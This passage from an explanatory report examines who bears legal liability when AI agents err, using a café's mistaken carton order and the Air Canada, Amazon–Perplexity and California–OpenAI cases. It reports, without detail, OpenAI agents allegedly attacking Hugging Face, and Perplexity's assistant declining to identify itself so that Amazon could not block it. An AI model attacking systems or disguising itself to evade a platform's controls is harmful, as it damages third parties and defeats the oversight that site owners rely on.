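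"Attribution" here means only connecting the order to a person instead of a machine. Other law determines who is liable, and the company keeps any claim it has against the contractor.

Under an optional exception in the Model Law, the supplier can't rely on the order if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it. If the company had ordered 10 cartons a month for two years, the supplier arguably should have known that it didn't expect an order for 100. But if the company's own logs recorded two similar errors by the agent, the company could have expected another, and the exception wouldn't apply.

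Businesses can settle some questions of legal responsibility by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this, which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted.

Agency law, the third set of rules, governs people who act for others. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, distinguishes two kinds of authority:

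- **Actual authority** exists when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act. An employee told to buy 10 cartons has no actual authority to buy 100.
- **Apparent authority** exists when the outsider reasonably believes the agent has authority, and that belief comes from the principal's own conduct. If the company had paid for earlier orders of 80 and 120 cartons without complaint, the supplier could reasonably believe that 100 was fine.

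Alice's private instruction wouldn't affect apparent authority, because the supplier never saw it. If a credential showed the supplier a $500 limit, that would affect apparent authority, because it would be hard for the supplier to believe in good faith that the agent could spend $3,000. Delegation tokens that display their limits could therefore protect the company as well as help investigators. The company could also lose its defence if it knowingly kept and used all 100 cartons, because that would ratify the purchase.

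These rules apply to the buying agent only by analogy, because the Restatement treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents. The rules can apply directly to the contractor, which is a company and can be the café company's legal agent.

| Rules | Must the café company pay for 100 cartons? | Evidence that could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| UETA | Usually | A stolen key, a skipped error check, or proof that Alice made the slip herself |
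| UNCITRAL Model Law | Yes, unless the country adopted the exception and both its conditions are met | Past orders, and the agent's earlier errors |
| Agency law, by analogy | Yes, if there was apparent authority or the company ratified the order | What the company had shown the supplier, including any spending limit |

### When a court still needs to know who acted

Under all three, the supplier can win without knowing whether the planning agent or the buying agent got the number wrong, but it does need to know whose agents they were. Arbel and colleagues say that whenever a human should be liable, the necessary first step is to identify the human in charge, whatever the court then decides.

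That step can be difficult, as with the contractor that pays for 12 clients' agents from one blockchain address. The Model Law would assign a purchase to whoever used the agent to make it, but nobody can apply that rule without knowing which of the 12 clients that was. In this dispute, the legal rule replaces causal attribution but still depends on principal attribution.

Causal evidence is needed when liability depends on fault or knowledge. A company suing its contractor for negligence has to show what the contractor did wrong and that this contributed to the loss. A prosecutor usually has to prove what a particular person knew or intended, which the name on an account can't establish.

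### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided the best-known case on a company's responsibility for its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it told Moffatt to apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

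Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$812, including interest and fees.

The important evidence was Moffatt's screenshot of what the chatbot had written on Air Canada's own website. Nobody had to explain why the chatbot got the policy wrong. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and its facts were unusually simple because Air Canada both ran the website and was responsible for the fares.

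### Amazon's case against Perplexity

When an AI agent acts inside a customer's account on a website, it involves the customer, the agent's developer and the website's owner. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity was deploying agents to log in to customers' accounts without telling Amazon. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. A district judge granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026.

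On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). The decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. On that evidence, the judges concluded that the user accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. They were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

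The ruling settles who entered the site, but not who made the decisions there. The user asked for a product, and Perplexity's servers worked out how to navigate Amazon to get it. The judges left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and whether different evidence about its control over the assistant would change the result. The case therefore does not establish a general rule that users are legally responsible for whatever their agents do.

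The central evidence in the dispute concerns the "user-agent string", a line of text that browsers normally send to websites to describe their software. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when a customer had switched on the assistant and so let Amazon block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first managed to block the assistant.

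Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If Amazon can prove this, it could matter a lot, because the August ruling was limited to the evidence the judges had.

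The new complaint relies more on contract law. The August ruling left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, and a claim based on those terms doesn't require proof that Perplexity "accessed" anything. Amazon is using the same terms against Meta's assistant, Muse, which it began blocking on 20 September. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can use what customers share without seeing their passwords.

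### Whether an agent needs permission of its own

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, argue that an agent's access derives from its user's. A customer who may buy cups by hand already has the right to buy them, so the only open question is whether she may use a program to do so. The right they propose has four limits: the user can withdraw it, the agent acts as her representative and not as a new account holder, the agent can't do anything she couldn't do, and the right changes only how she uses the account.

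Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, reach a similar position from the general idea of delegated authority, in which a delegate uses the principal's entitlement and doesn't need its own. They add that agents should state their purpose and who authorised them.

Amazon can answer that customers who accept terms forbidding unauthorised agents have no right to use such agents. Zhang and Xu are arguing about who *should* control this choice, so citing the current terms doesn't refute them. They also accept that platforms have good reasons to restrict some agents, such as preventing fraud and protecting other users' privacy.

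Their economic model compares three arrangements. If platforms can exclude any agent, users and developers invest too little in useful agents, because a platform could later shut those agents out. If users have a guaranteed right to delegate, developers invest too little in safety, because other people bear some of the harm. The third arrangement, which makes platforms admit certified agents but lets them refuse the rest, does best in their simulations. The simulations are illustrative and do not estimate any real dispute.

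Certification would require explicit authorisation and records that an auditor can check, so it would supply evidence that Amazon lacked. The argument also has a drawback for users, because if an agent has only its user's rights, the user is the natural first person to ask when it breaks the account's rules. The developer could still be responsible, since its design may have caused the breach.

### California's suit against OpenAI

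California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has ruled on these allegations.

OpenAI publicly named the agents as its own before the suit began, which settled the hardest part of attribution. Because OpenAI developed and operated them, the state shouldn't need to establish which agent took each step. OpenAI's prior knowledge is likely to matter more. Records of its staff's earlier inquiries into odd behaviour in the same kind of test could support either side's argument about whether the attack was foreseeable.

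### Laws against blaming the AI

Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defence to liability, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Similarly, under Article 10 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, using an automated system doesn't by itself excuse a party from the consequences of breaking a legal rule, unless other law provides otherwise.

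AB 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable, because defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. If the café company sued its contractor in California, the contractor couldn't plead that the agent had decided by itself to buy 100 cartons, but it could plead that the company had refused to pay for a spending limit. Good records matter more under this rule because the remaining defences depend on evidence of what people did and could have foreseen.

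### Sharing the loss between user, operator and developer

Suppose the café company pays the $3,000 and sends back the 90 extra cartons, which cost $2,700. The supplier refunds $1,800, leaving a loss of $900. Three parties contributed to the loss. The company gave the agent access to far more money than it needed, the contractor set no maximum quantity, and the developer's model misread a number. Their contracts may already say who bears the loss. If not, there are three main positions on who should.

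**Strict liability** would make the user or the operator pay without proof of fault. The injured party gets paid quickly, and whoever chose to use or run an agent has a reason to choose carefully and buy insurance. But the user and the operator may both be unable to fix the defect that caused the harm. If the model misreads numbers, always making the café company pay gives the developer little reason to improve it. Supporters can reply that the company may recover the money from the developer or switch to a better model. That works for a large customer, but a café chain probably has to accept the developer's standard terms, which may exclude such claims.

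**Shares by fault** would divide the loss according to how careless each party was. A court might assign 20% to the company, 50% to the contractor and 30% to the developer, so they would pay $180, $450 and $270. This is fairer in principle, but it seems to require finding the step that caused the error, which investigators often can't do even with full records.

The reply is stronger than it first appears, because a court can judge a missing safeguard without finding the step where the error began. A limit of 20 cartons would have stopped the order whichever agent misread the number, so the contractor's failure to set one contributed to the loss. The court only has to decide whether a careful contractor would have set that limit. The method works less well against the developer, since proving that a model was carelessly built may take evidence that only the developer has. The court also has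 to measure real opportunities to prevent harm, or the largest share could fall on an employee who approved the order but had no time to check it.

**A presumption against whoever failed to keep records** would apply when evidence is missing. If the contractor deleted the messages between the agents, the court would presume that the contractor's part of the system caused the error, and the contractor would owe the $900 unless it proved otherwise. Without this rule, an operator whose logs would show repeated errors would be better off not keeping them.

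EU law already has a similar rule. Under the 2024 product liability directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered. The directive compensates individuals for harms such as injury and damaged property, so it wouldn't compensate a company for excess cups.

A presumption against a party with missing logs can punish the wrong party. Logs can be lost by accident, and a small operator that deletes customers' data for privacy reasons could end up paying for a developer's mistake. The presumption could also push everyone to store everything indefinitely. Lawmakers could limit both problems by listing the records each party must keep for a fixed period and letting a party rebut the presumption with other evidence. False logs are a harder problem, because they would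 satisfy the rule as well as true ones unless someone outside the operator's control holds a copy or a cryptographic fingerprint of the original.

The three positions suit different disputes, so a legal system could use all of them. The supplier did nothing wrong and can't see inside the café company's systems, so it should be able to collect from the company without proving fault. The company and its contractor can see much more, so fault is a reasonable way to divide the loss between them. The presumption is useful when one of them should have kept a record and can't produce it. If the contractor has lost the agents' messages but can show that the company turned down a purchase limit, the contractor would have a good case for paying less than the full $900.
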